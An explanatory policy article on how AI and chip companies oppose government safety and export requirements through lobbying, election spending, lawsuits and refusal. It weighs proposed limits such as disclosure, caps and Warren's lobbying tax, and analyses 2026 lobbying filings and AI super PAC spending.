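# Limits on Technology Industry Lobbying Against Government AI Requirements

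## How companies oppose AI requirements, and the kinds of limit available

Limits on technology industry lobbying are rules that restrict how companies may oppose government requirements. Here, the companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems or the chips that run them, and the requirements concern safety and security, such as publishing a plan for managing risk, submitting to an audit, reporting an accident, or getting permission before selling a chip abroad. Companies lobby against some of these requirements, spend money on elections and go to court. Critics of the industry want to restrict some or all of that activity, and their opponents reply that arguing with the government is a right.

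Major AI companies' spending on lobbyists spiked in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Washington watchdog group POGO. In November, Democrats won control of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects those majorities to press for AI safety legislation, but it calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

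### What counts as a requirement

A government AI requirement is a binding duty on an AI or chip company. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), so it does not count.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is an example on the safety side. It applies to "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and comply with it. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework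 must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute sets no danger threshold itself. The state holds each developer to its own framework, so the law's effect depends largely on how demanding a framework the developer chooses to write.

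Export licences are the security example. A US company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department. Until January 2026 the agency presumed it would refuse. The agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. So the government can loosen a requirement a great deal without removing it, and a chip company may care more about the standard of review than about whether it needs a licence.

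Requirements are also getting stricter. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that extended licensing to chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips' worth. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties that would require incident reports and independent audits. Crowell & Moring note that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

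### Five ways to oppose a requirement

A company that dislikes a requirement can inform officials, press them, spend on elections, sue, or refuse.

Informing means giving officials facts and analysis, such as what a model can do, how a test works, and what a rule would cost. Officials need this because the company trained the model and ran the tests, and may know more about it than anyone in government. SB 53 relies on developers' own assessments and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The January chip rule likewise depends on figures the exporter holds, such as how many units it has shipped domestically, though the agency plans to check them. A government that refused to hear from companies would set thresholds without some of the information it needs. But an agency that learns everything it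 knows from the companies it regulates could become subject to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry instead of the public, even if nobody behaves badly.

Pressing means trying to get a particular decision from an official, usually through a trade association or through lobbyists, who are paid to contact lawmakers or officials and influence their decisions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which speaks for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents of California's SB 53 had more success. A California Assembly committee analysis records that, "to address opposition concerns", legislators dropped a requirement for independent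 audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The opposition clearly changed the bill, but it is harder to say whether it did so by pressure or by persuasion. A legislator might honestly conclude that a $100 million company should not face the same requirements as a much larger one, but that would not explain dropping the audits, which the largest developers would have faced too.

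Much of the companies' lobbying in Washington concerns preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter. Preemption appeals to companies because one federal statute could displace many state laws at once. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bluntest version of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and risk transparency. One of its sponsors has since proposed "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would survive.

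The distinction between informing officials and pressing them for an outcome is clear in principle but hard to apply in practice. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, about $561 billion of it from extra tax revenue as AI spreads faster. A budget official might well want to read this estimate, but it is also an argument for the outcome CCIA seeks, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

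US federal law distinguishes lobbying from other communication mostly by channel, not by whether it offers facts or applies pressure. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication on a client's behalf to a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior executive official about legislation, rules, policy or the award of things like contracts and licences. The Act exempts testimony to Congress, comments in a public proceeding, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. An engineer's memo on chip performance is therefore exempt if an official asked for it, but the same memo may be lobbying if the company sent it unprompted.

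The Act defines a lobbyist even more narrowly, as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who phones the president every few weeks would not qualify if the calls and the preparation for them took up less than a fifth of the job. Companies and their critics also cannot always comment publicly before a rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its January chip rule without advance notice or a comment period, as export control law allows. The November rule invites comments, but only after it is in force.

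Companies can spend money on elections to influence who holds office. In the United States they do this mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Such uncoordinated spending is called independent expenditure, and the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 allowed corporations to engage in it. Super PACs often work with dark money groups, which are organisations, usually nonprofits, that spend on politics without naming their donors. For example, the industry network Leading the Future pairs super PACs with a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by the Intercept and NOTUS. According to the newsletter, campaigners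 for tougher rules also have wealthy backers and a transparency problem.

Companies can sue to block a requirement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law that required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. In one, xAI argued that making developers publish a summary of how they manage the risk of discrimination forced it to adopt the state's own view of the subject, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. A company could try a similar argument against laws like California's that require a published risk framework, although describing one's own safety practices expresses less of a viewpoint.

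The US Justice Department then joined the case on xAI's side, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it. By July the state had repealed the law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). This sequence does not prove that the suit caused the repeal, but enforcement against xAI was paused before any judge ruled on the request to block the law.

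xAI did worse in a second suit, which challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people. In September a federal judge declined to suspend the ban, finding that the "public interest tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The judge also faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists an appeal filed the day of the ruling.

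A company can refuse to comply with a requirement, either by breaking the rule and accepting the penalty or by keeping its product out of the jurisdiction. For a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the top penalty for a single violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, which is a weak deterrent unless there are many violations. A company can also refuse to sell to the government on the government's terms. The AI developer Anthropic had this kind of dispute with the US Department of War.

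### Nine kinds of limit

Governments have enacted some of the following limits, and others remain proposals.

- Disclosure makes companies and lobbyists report whom they pay, how much and on what subject, and it reaches pressing and election spending without stopping either.
- A cooling-off period bars a former official from lobbying former colleagues for a set time, so it reaches pressing through hired insiders.
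- Contact limits have officials meet an industry only when necessary and on the record, which reaches informing and pressing together.
- A ban on using public money stops a company from paying for lobbying out of government funds, and so reaches the part of pressing that taxpayers would otherwise finance.
- A contractor ban forbids companies that hold federal contracts to give money to federal campaigns or super PACs, which reaches election spending.
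- A tax on lobbying raises the price of pressing.
- Removal of corporate power to spend reaches election spending through company law, because a state that creates corporations can try to leave this power out of what it grants them.
- Penalties for resisting, such as fines or the loss of government business, mostly reach refusal, though an official could aim them at a company that sued or spoke out.
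- Public expertise means that the government hires its own engineers and testers, so that officials depend less on what companies tell them.

Most of these limits apply to lobbying and election spending. Almost none apply to lawsuits, so a company whose lobbying was taxed and whose election spending was banned could still sue. Limits on contact with officials restrict too much, because they reduce the flow of useful information along with the pressure. Public expertise complements contact limits because it replaces some of the information officials would lose. It doesn't restrict anyone's speech, but the government has to pay for it.

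The 1995 Act relies on disclosure. Congress found that publicity about paid lobbyists' efforts "will increase public confidence in the integrity of Government" (OpenJurist, *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities*), which is a claim about trust rather than outcomes. When Congress strengthened the law in 2007, it added a clause saying that the amendments should not be read to prohibit anything protected by the First Amendment's guarantees of speech, religion and association (GovInfo). The disclosure rules also have gaps. When companies hire lobbyists through an association, the Act treats the association as the client, not its members, so a company can leave an unpopular argument to its trade group.

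### The two questions

Industry already loses some fights over AI requirements with few limits in place, as it did in Connecticut and in the 99 to 1 Senate vote, and it wins others, as it did when California dropped audits. A good test of whether a limit changes policy would compare similar requirements with and without the limit. It would also account for companies moving money from a restricted channel to an open one, since a rule that shifts spending from lobbyists to super PACs may leave policy unchanged.

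A limit on lobbying can also restrict free speech, the right to petition (the First Amendment right to ask the government to act or refrain from acting), and the commercial freedom to decide how to spend money and with whom to do business. Disclosure requirements restrict these freedoms relatively little, but a penalty for filing a lawsuit would directly restrict the right to petition. Companies that want stricter rules face the same restrictions, because a lobbying tax or contact limit applies just as much to a developer asking Congress for mandatory audits as to one asking it to drop them.

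## Arguments for and against limiting lobbying

The strength of the case for limiting lobbying depends on whether lobbying pulls policy away from what is good for the public or mainly gives officials information they need. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### Who organises

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake will organise to influence government, while large groups whose members each have a little at stake mostly won't. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and would be worth $2 to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having, because its benefits total $600 million and its costs total $500 million. But each company could justify spending millions of dollars to stop it, and hardly anyone would write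 to Congress for $2.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler built on Olson's idea. He expected well-organised producers to beat unorganised consumers because producers can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office (ProMarket, 2021). He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists came to call this capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

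An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but says its most famous line overclaims. The line is also awkward for people who want to limit AI lobbying, because if industries end up owning their regulation, one natural conclusion is that governments should regulate less. The law professor Gregory Dickinson draws roughly that conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that courts should mostly apply existing law to new technologies, because legislators who write special rules will depend on the largest companies for advice.

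Dickinson's main example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. Industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than defeat it, and according to Dickinson they won favourable definitions and exceptions. Large companies could also absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and he accepts that the law gave users new rights.

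Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for "regulatory moats", meaning rules that shut out rivals, and that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. The privacy law is some evidence against this view. A March 2025 letter, which Dickinson cites, may be too. In it, OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it described DeepSeek as state-controlled, so its motive could have been security, competition or both. The changes to California's SB 53 fit Ball's view better, since the higher revenue threshold spared smaller developers the heaviest duties.

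If Ball is right, he has answered the complaint that companies use regulation to keep out competitors. But the main reason people propose limits on AI lobbying is a separate complaint, that companies weaken regulation.

Ball also argues that organised groups outside the technology industry would lobby over AI rules. Advanced AI threatens the income of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, and he expects them to press any central AI regulator for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. A limit that covered only technology companies would leave these groups free to lobby for strict rules that mainly protect their own jobs.

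### Private gain at public cost

In *Lobbying, Rent-Seeking, and the Constitution* (2012), Richard Hasen, a law professor who specialises in elections, argues for restricting lobbyists on the grounds that lobbying makes the country poorer. Part of the harm comes from rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture government transfers instead of producing something. The rest comes from the wasteful laws that lobbyists tend to ask for. Hasen chose this rationale partly because he doubted that courts would accept the more familiar ones of preventing corruption and equalising influence.

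According to Wechsler's (2014) summary in *Winter Reading*, Hasen thinks lobbying works best on issues the public isn't watching and officials don't much care about. Lobbyists win more often on the details of a bill than on its main purpose, and blocking a rule takes less expertise than writing one. AI policy has followed this pattern at least once. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in a public vote, but amendments that few voters would have noticed removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

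The rent-seeking argument doesn't fit every kind of AI lobbying, though. A company that asks for a subsidy is seeking a transfer, while one that fights an audit requirement is trying to avoid a cost. If the audits would prevent more harm than they cost, blocking them makes the public worse off, but if they would be useless paperwork, blocking them saves money. So Hasen's rationale can't show that lobbying against a requirement is harmful unless someone first judges whether the requirement is worthwhile.

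Hasen prefers cooling-off periods and restrictions on lobbyists raising money for politicians, because these interfere less with speech than a ban on lobbying would. He wants officials to hear the most useful information, not just the best-connected person. He also worries that disclosure can backfire, because a public record of how much a lobbyist has raised for a politician may add to the lobbyist's standing.

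The law professor Josh Blackman argues in *On Rent-Seeking and Lobbyists* (2011) that governments should reduce what they can hand out, so that there is less to lobby for. This could work for subsidies, but it is much less helpful for safety requirements, because a government that dropped chip licensing to stop companies lobbying about it would be giving those companies what they wanted.

Hasen himself doubts that limits would transform politics. In *Fixing Washington*, a review of two books on money in politics, Hasen (2012) blames much of Congress's failure on partisanship and on procedures such as the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill. He thinks money matters less on prominent issues like immigration. If AI safety becomes that prominent, a divided government could block a federal law even if no company lobbied against it.

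### What lobbyists supply

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that two views of lobbying fail to explain most of what lobbyists do. People often see lobbying as a trade of a company's campaign money for a lawmaker's vote. Others see it as persuasion, in which a lobbyist uses information to change a lawmaker's mind.

Lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which would make little sense if their aim were to buy votes or change minds. The sums also look too small to buy votes. The typical donation from a political action committee, a fund that gives limited amounts to candidates, was well under $1,000. One careful study found that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill. Lawmakers also regularly give time to research institutes and public interest groups that have no campaign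 money to offer.

Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying in terms of the lawmaker's workload. Members of Congress care about many bills at once, and influencing any of them takes work, but members have little time and few staff. Lobbyists give research, political intelligence and labour to members who already share their goals, which lets those members do more to advance them. In economic terms, the lobbyist loosens the lawmaker's budget constraint without changing the lawmaker's preferences. For example, if a senator who already favours looser chip controls has nobody on staff with time to draft an amendment, a company's lobbyist could draft it.

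This theory seems to have held up reasonably well. Serlin and You (2026) write that a large body of evidence on how lobbying works does not fit the trade theory well. Their subject is trade policy, which is close to export controls.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, limits on lobbying would leave lawmakers with less help and would also hurt safety advocates. A small nonprofit that understands how to test models can get a meeting because its work is useful, even though it has no money to give. A rule against unnecessary meetings would also apply to the nonprofit, which couldn't turn to advertising or lawsuits as easily as a large company could.

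Lobbying can still do harm under this theory. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying matters because it helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyists. If chip companies can pay for ten people to assist their allies and safety groups can pay for one, the companies' allies will get more done, even if nobody's opinion changes. A legislature could correct some of this imbalance by hiring more staff of its own.

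### A model of a lobbying contest

The economist Gary Becker, whom Dickinson quotes, wrote in 1983 that political influence "can be expanded by expenditures of time and money". In a contest model of this idea, two sides compete over a decision, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose that defeating a requirement is worth 900 to industry and that keeping it is worth 100 to its opponents. The units could be millions of dollars. If industry spends *x* and the opponents spend *y*, their expected gains are:

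- Industry: 900 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*
- Opponents: 100 × *y* / (*x* + *y*) − *y*

Each side keeps spending until another unit would cost more than it adds to the expected gain. Industry reaches that point when 900*y* = (*x* + *y*)², and the opponents when 100*x* = (*x* + *y*)². Both equations hold only if *x* is nine times *y*, so industry spends 81, the opponents spend 9, and industry wins 90 percent of the time.

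If the law caps industry's spending at 9, the opponents' equation becomes 900 = (9 + *y*)², so they raise their spending from 9 to 21. They spend more because their money now has a good chance of changing the result. Industry's chance of winning falls to 9 out of 30, or 30 percent. The effect is this large only because the cap applies to industry alone. If both sides were capped at 9, each would win half the time.

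A tax has a much weaker effect than the cap. With a 75 percent tax, each unit of lobbying costs industry 1.75, which affects its choices as much as cutting its stake from 900 to about 514. Industry then spends about 70 before tax and the opponents spend about 14, so industry still wins about 84 percent of the time. The tax rate would have to be 2,000 percent to match the cap.

| Rule | Industry spends | Opponents spend | Industry's chance |
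|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Cap of 9 on industry | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Cap of 9 on both sides | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 75% tax on industry | 70 (plus tax) | 14 | 84% |

If 900 and 100 are the true values of the decision to everyone affected, the cap makes the better outcome less likely, because it cuts industry's chance of winning. The case for the cap relies on Olson's point that most of the public never organises, so the opponents' 100 understates the public's stake. Leaving aside the money spent on the contest, the cap improves the expected result only if the requirement's true value to the public is more than 900.

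Organisation matters on industry's side as well. If nine companies each had 100 at stake and didn't coordinate, each would consider only its own 100. Together they would spend 25, their opponents would also spend 25, and each side would have an even chance of winning. So much of industry's advantage in the model comes from coordinating, which companies can do through a trade association.

The model treats a true report and a misleading advertisement as equally useful if they cost the same, so it doesn't count the information lost under a cap. But a cap might stop a company from paying for the study that shows a rule won't work.

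In Hall and Deardorff's model, lobbyists help lawmakers who already agree with them. AI requirements have supporters and opponents in Congress before any lobbying money is spent. That money might matter a lot when the two sides are nearly equal in size and hardly at all when one is much larger. The industry is also divided, since some AI companies ask for rules that others oppose.

The model covers only lobbying, and Hasen takes seriously the objection that money in politics is "hydraulic", flowing around whatever blocks it. Suppose industry can lobby up to the cap of 9 and then turn to election spending that is half as effective per dollar. Its chance of winning is then about 82 percent, compared with 30 percent if it can only lobby. A cap on lobbying alone might therefore achieve little, and limiting other political spending raises harder questions about free speech.

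### Senator Warren's tax on heavy lobbying

Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a lobbying tax on 2 October 2019, while running for president (The Washington Times, 2019). Her plan, *Excessive Lobbying Tax*, would tax every corporation and trade organisation that spends more than $500,000 a year on lobbying the federal government. The rate would be 35 percent on spending between $500,000 and $1 million, 60 percent on spending between $1 million and $5 million, and 75 percent on anything above that. A company that spent $10 million would owe about $6.3 million.

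Warren's staff applied these rates to lobbying records from 2009 to 2018. The tax would have raised an estimated $10 billion from more than 1,600 companies and trade groups. Microsoft and 50 others would have reached the top rate every year. The US Chamber of Commerce would have owed the most, about $770 million. The industries that would have paid most included pharmaceuticals, insurance and oil, so Warren did not design the tax with AI in mind.

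The tax would exempt charities and social welfare organisations, according to The Fiscal Times. The exemption would protect many safety advocates, but industry could also set up nonprofits and lobby through them.

In the contest model, a 75 percent tax barely helps the opponents, and Warren's average rate would be lower than that. But she also planned to spend the revenue on countering the lobbying. The tax a company paid on lobbying against an agency's rule would go to that agency. Other revenue would help bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technology, and create a public advocate to represent ordinary people when agencies write rules.

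In the model, giving the tax revenue to the opposing side matters far more than the tax itself. If all of the revenue goes to that side and buys influence as effectively as industry's own money, industry's chance of winning falls from 84 percent to about 51 percent. Industry also spends much less, because each unit it spends helps fund its opponents.

Warren's example is a rule the Department of Labor proposed in October 2010, which would have stopped financial advisers from putting their own commissions ahead of their clients' retirement savings. Banks and trade groups sent long objections. By Warren's account, the department had to respond to each concern and lacked the staff to do so quickly. It withdrew the rule in September 2011. It tried again in 2015, but the rule had not fully taken effect when Donald Trump became president. His administration delayed it and then declined to defend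 it in court. More staff might have saved the first version, although a later president could still have ended it.

Opponents say the lobbying tax would punish people for using a constitutional right. The campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, in *Elizabeth Warren to Impose "Lobbying Tax" on Americans Exercising their Constitutional Rights*, objects to taxing people for petitioning the government and to the government using the money against those who paid it. The second objection seems weaker to the extent that the money pays for engineers and economists to check a company's claims, since agencies already use ordinary tax revenue for that. It is stronger if an agency uses the money to campaign for its own rule.

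The right to petition may not cover everything lobbyists do. *Lobbying and the Petition Clause* (Blackhawk, 2016) argues from history that petitioners should be entitled to consideration and a response, but that the right should protect only practices that resemble traditional petitioning. Under this approach, a company could still file a formal objection to an AI rule and get an answer, but Congress would have more freedom to regulate private access to officials.

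### When the requirement protects national security

Supporters of limits have an extra argument when AI requirements exist to keep dangerous models or powerful chips away from hostile governments. Most bad regulation can be fixed later, as when Congress strengthens a weak privacy rule, but nobody can take back a model's weights once a foreign government steals them, because it can copy them as often as it likes. Ball notes that anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

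Suppose keeping an unnecessary control would cost $20 billion before the government noticed its mistake, and dropping a necessary one would do $500 billion of permanent damage. The government should then keep the control if there is more than about a 4 percent chance that it is necessary.

This is a reason to be slow to drop security controls. It justifies limits on lobbying only if lobbying leads governments to drop necessary controls more often than unnecessary ones. A government could also respond to the risk by demanding stronger evidence before it loosens a control, without restricting who may argue for loosening it. Controls can also cause lasting losses, for example if foreign customers switch to another country's chips and never switch back.

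Governments also make mistakes about security. A supporter of strict controls might call the Commerce Department's looser January rule on chip sales to China a mistake, a chip company might say the same about the stricter November rule, and both would want to be able to tell the government.

Secrecy makes outside criticism more valuable. Officials may base a security decision on classified evidence that journalists and independent experts can't see. The public also had no chance to comment on either chip rule before it took effect. With so few public checks, a private meeting with a company that understands the chips could be the only chance to catch an error in advance.

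Secrecy also makes the company's claims hard to check. If a chip maker tells an official in private that a chip is too weak to matter, the official may have nobody independent to ask. In 2025 Ball described the Bureau of Industry and Security as underfunded and reliant on outdated computer systems, even though both parties in Congress often supported its work on the controls. An agency in that condition will struggle to test what companies tell it. A record of such meetings would let a second expert review the claims, but if the discussion involved classified information, that expert would need a security clearance and would probably have to work for the government.

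## What spending records show, and proposals for fuller disclosure

Two sets of federal records cover most of the money that AI companies spend on politics. Companies file lobbying reports with Congress under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, and political committees report their election spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### Lobbying reports

Companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports giving their total lobbying spending, the lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills the lobbyists worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in a bill called the AI Overwatch Act, and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*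 (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests of advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

A company doesn't have to name the officials it met, break down its spending by subject or say what it wanted in its lobbying filings. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, a bill's appearance in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported it. Anthropic generally favours more regulation, but nobody could tell from its filing whether it wanted Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act's export controls, rewrite them or drop them.

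Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). All three amounts were records. The older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and Apple spent $3.1 million.

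Most of the growth comes from the newer companies. Meta's spending hardly changed from the $5.8 million it reported a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*), which brings its total through September to about $5.6 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

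POGO gives a total of about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter, but the three figures above add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reported under a definition in the tax code and the other two used the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Those definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why two totals of the same three filings would differ. POGO may also have included the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients. If so, it counted some money twice, because a company's own report should already include what it pays those firms.

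Totals for "AI lobbying" are even less certain. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. But the biggest technology companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, and they don't report spending by subject, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerned AI. The number of lobbyists may be a better measure if, as Hall and Deardorff argue, lobbyists mainly supply labour. Six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

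American figures are also hard to compare with European ones, because organisations in the European Union's Transparency Register estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a range instead of giving a quarterly total.

### Two rival election networks

Election records are more informative, because a super PAC has to name its donors and say which candidates it is supporting or opposing.

Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks by number of candidates, started in August 2025. It has raised about $125 million, chiefly from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's founders. Using FEC filings, Koltai found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) that the network's main committee mostly passes money to two others. It had given $20 million each to Think Big, which backs Democrats,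 and American Mission, which backs Republicans. According to Citation Needed, a project by the technology writer Molly White, the network wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, denied that it opposes state laws.

Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Its main organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, run by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The nonprofit funds the super PACs Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. It wants tighter AI rules and opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate federal safeguards, though Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress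 passed comprehensive legislation.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that its gifts had reached $40 million by August. Anthropic required the group to use the first gift to educate the public about AI policy and not for political purposes. This condition may matter less than it seems, because a group with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections.

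The table combines a post-election tally reported by NDTV Profit with The Intercept's count of general-election spending up to 26 October, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| General-election spending to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
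| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races uncalled) | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Public First's total may not be comparable with its rival's, because a nonprofit can spend money on public education that never appears in FEC records.

Of these two networks, the one that wants more regulation says it spent more. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim fits state elections better. Jenkins reports that over $20 million in AI money had gone to state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google, and that Meta's super PACs were ready to spend $65 million.

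Neither AI network spent an enormous amount by the standards of the 2026 elections. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million. But the AI networks' money could still matter a great deal in a single race.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would probably decide who held it. Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent.

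Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but so much else influenced the race that it's unclear how much its spending, or any other group's, contributed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash almost won him the seat. Calvin's side had an interest in that explanation, and he left out that Public First's network spent about $15 million promoting Bores, nearly twice what its rival spent attacking him, which could explain much of the rise. Lasher also had the governor's endorsement and about $10 million in help from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to HR NEWS.

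In Bores' race, a limit that kept both networks from spending would have removed more support for him than opposition. A ban on corporate donations alone would have been less even-handed, because it would have missed the large personal gifts that the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders made to Leading the Future, while catching any election money from Anthropic itself.

### Why win rates don't measure influence

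Leading the Future's candidates won about 85 percent of their races and Public First's won about 59 percent. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so the difference does not show that the group was better at winning elections.

If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30 percent chance, it should expect about 40 of the 48 to win even if its money makes no difference. Leading the Future's record of 41 wins is close to that number.

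Close races are a better test of the network's spending. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report that the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* summarises. They included Senator Darline Graham in heavily Republican South Carolina. The network spent more than $4.1 million on her, according to NDTV Profit. These losses don't prove that the money was useless, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and some of the losing Republicans might have lost by more without it.

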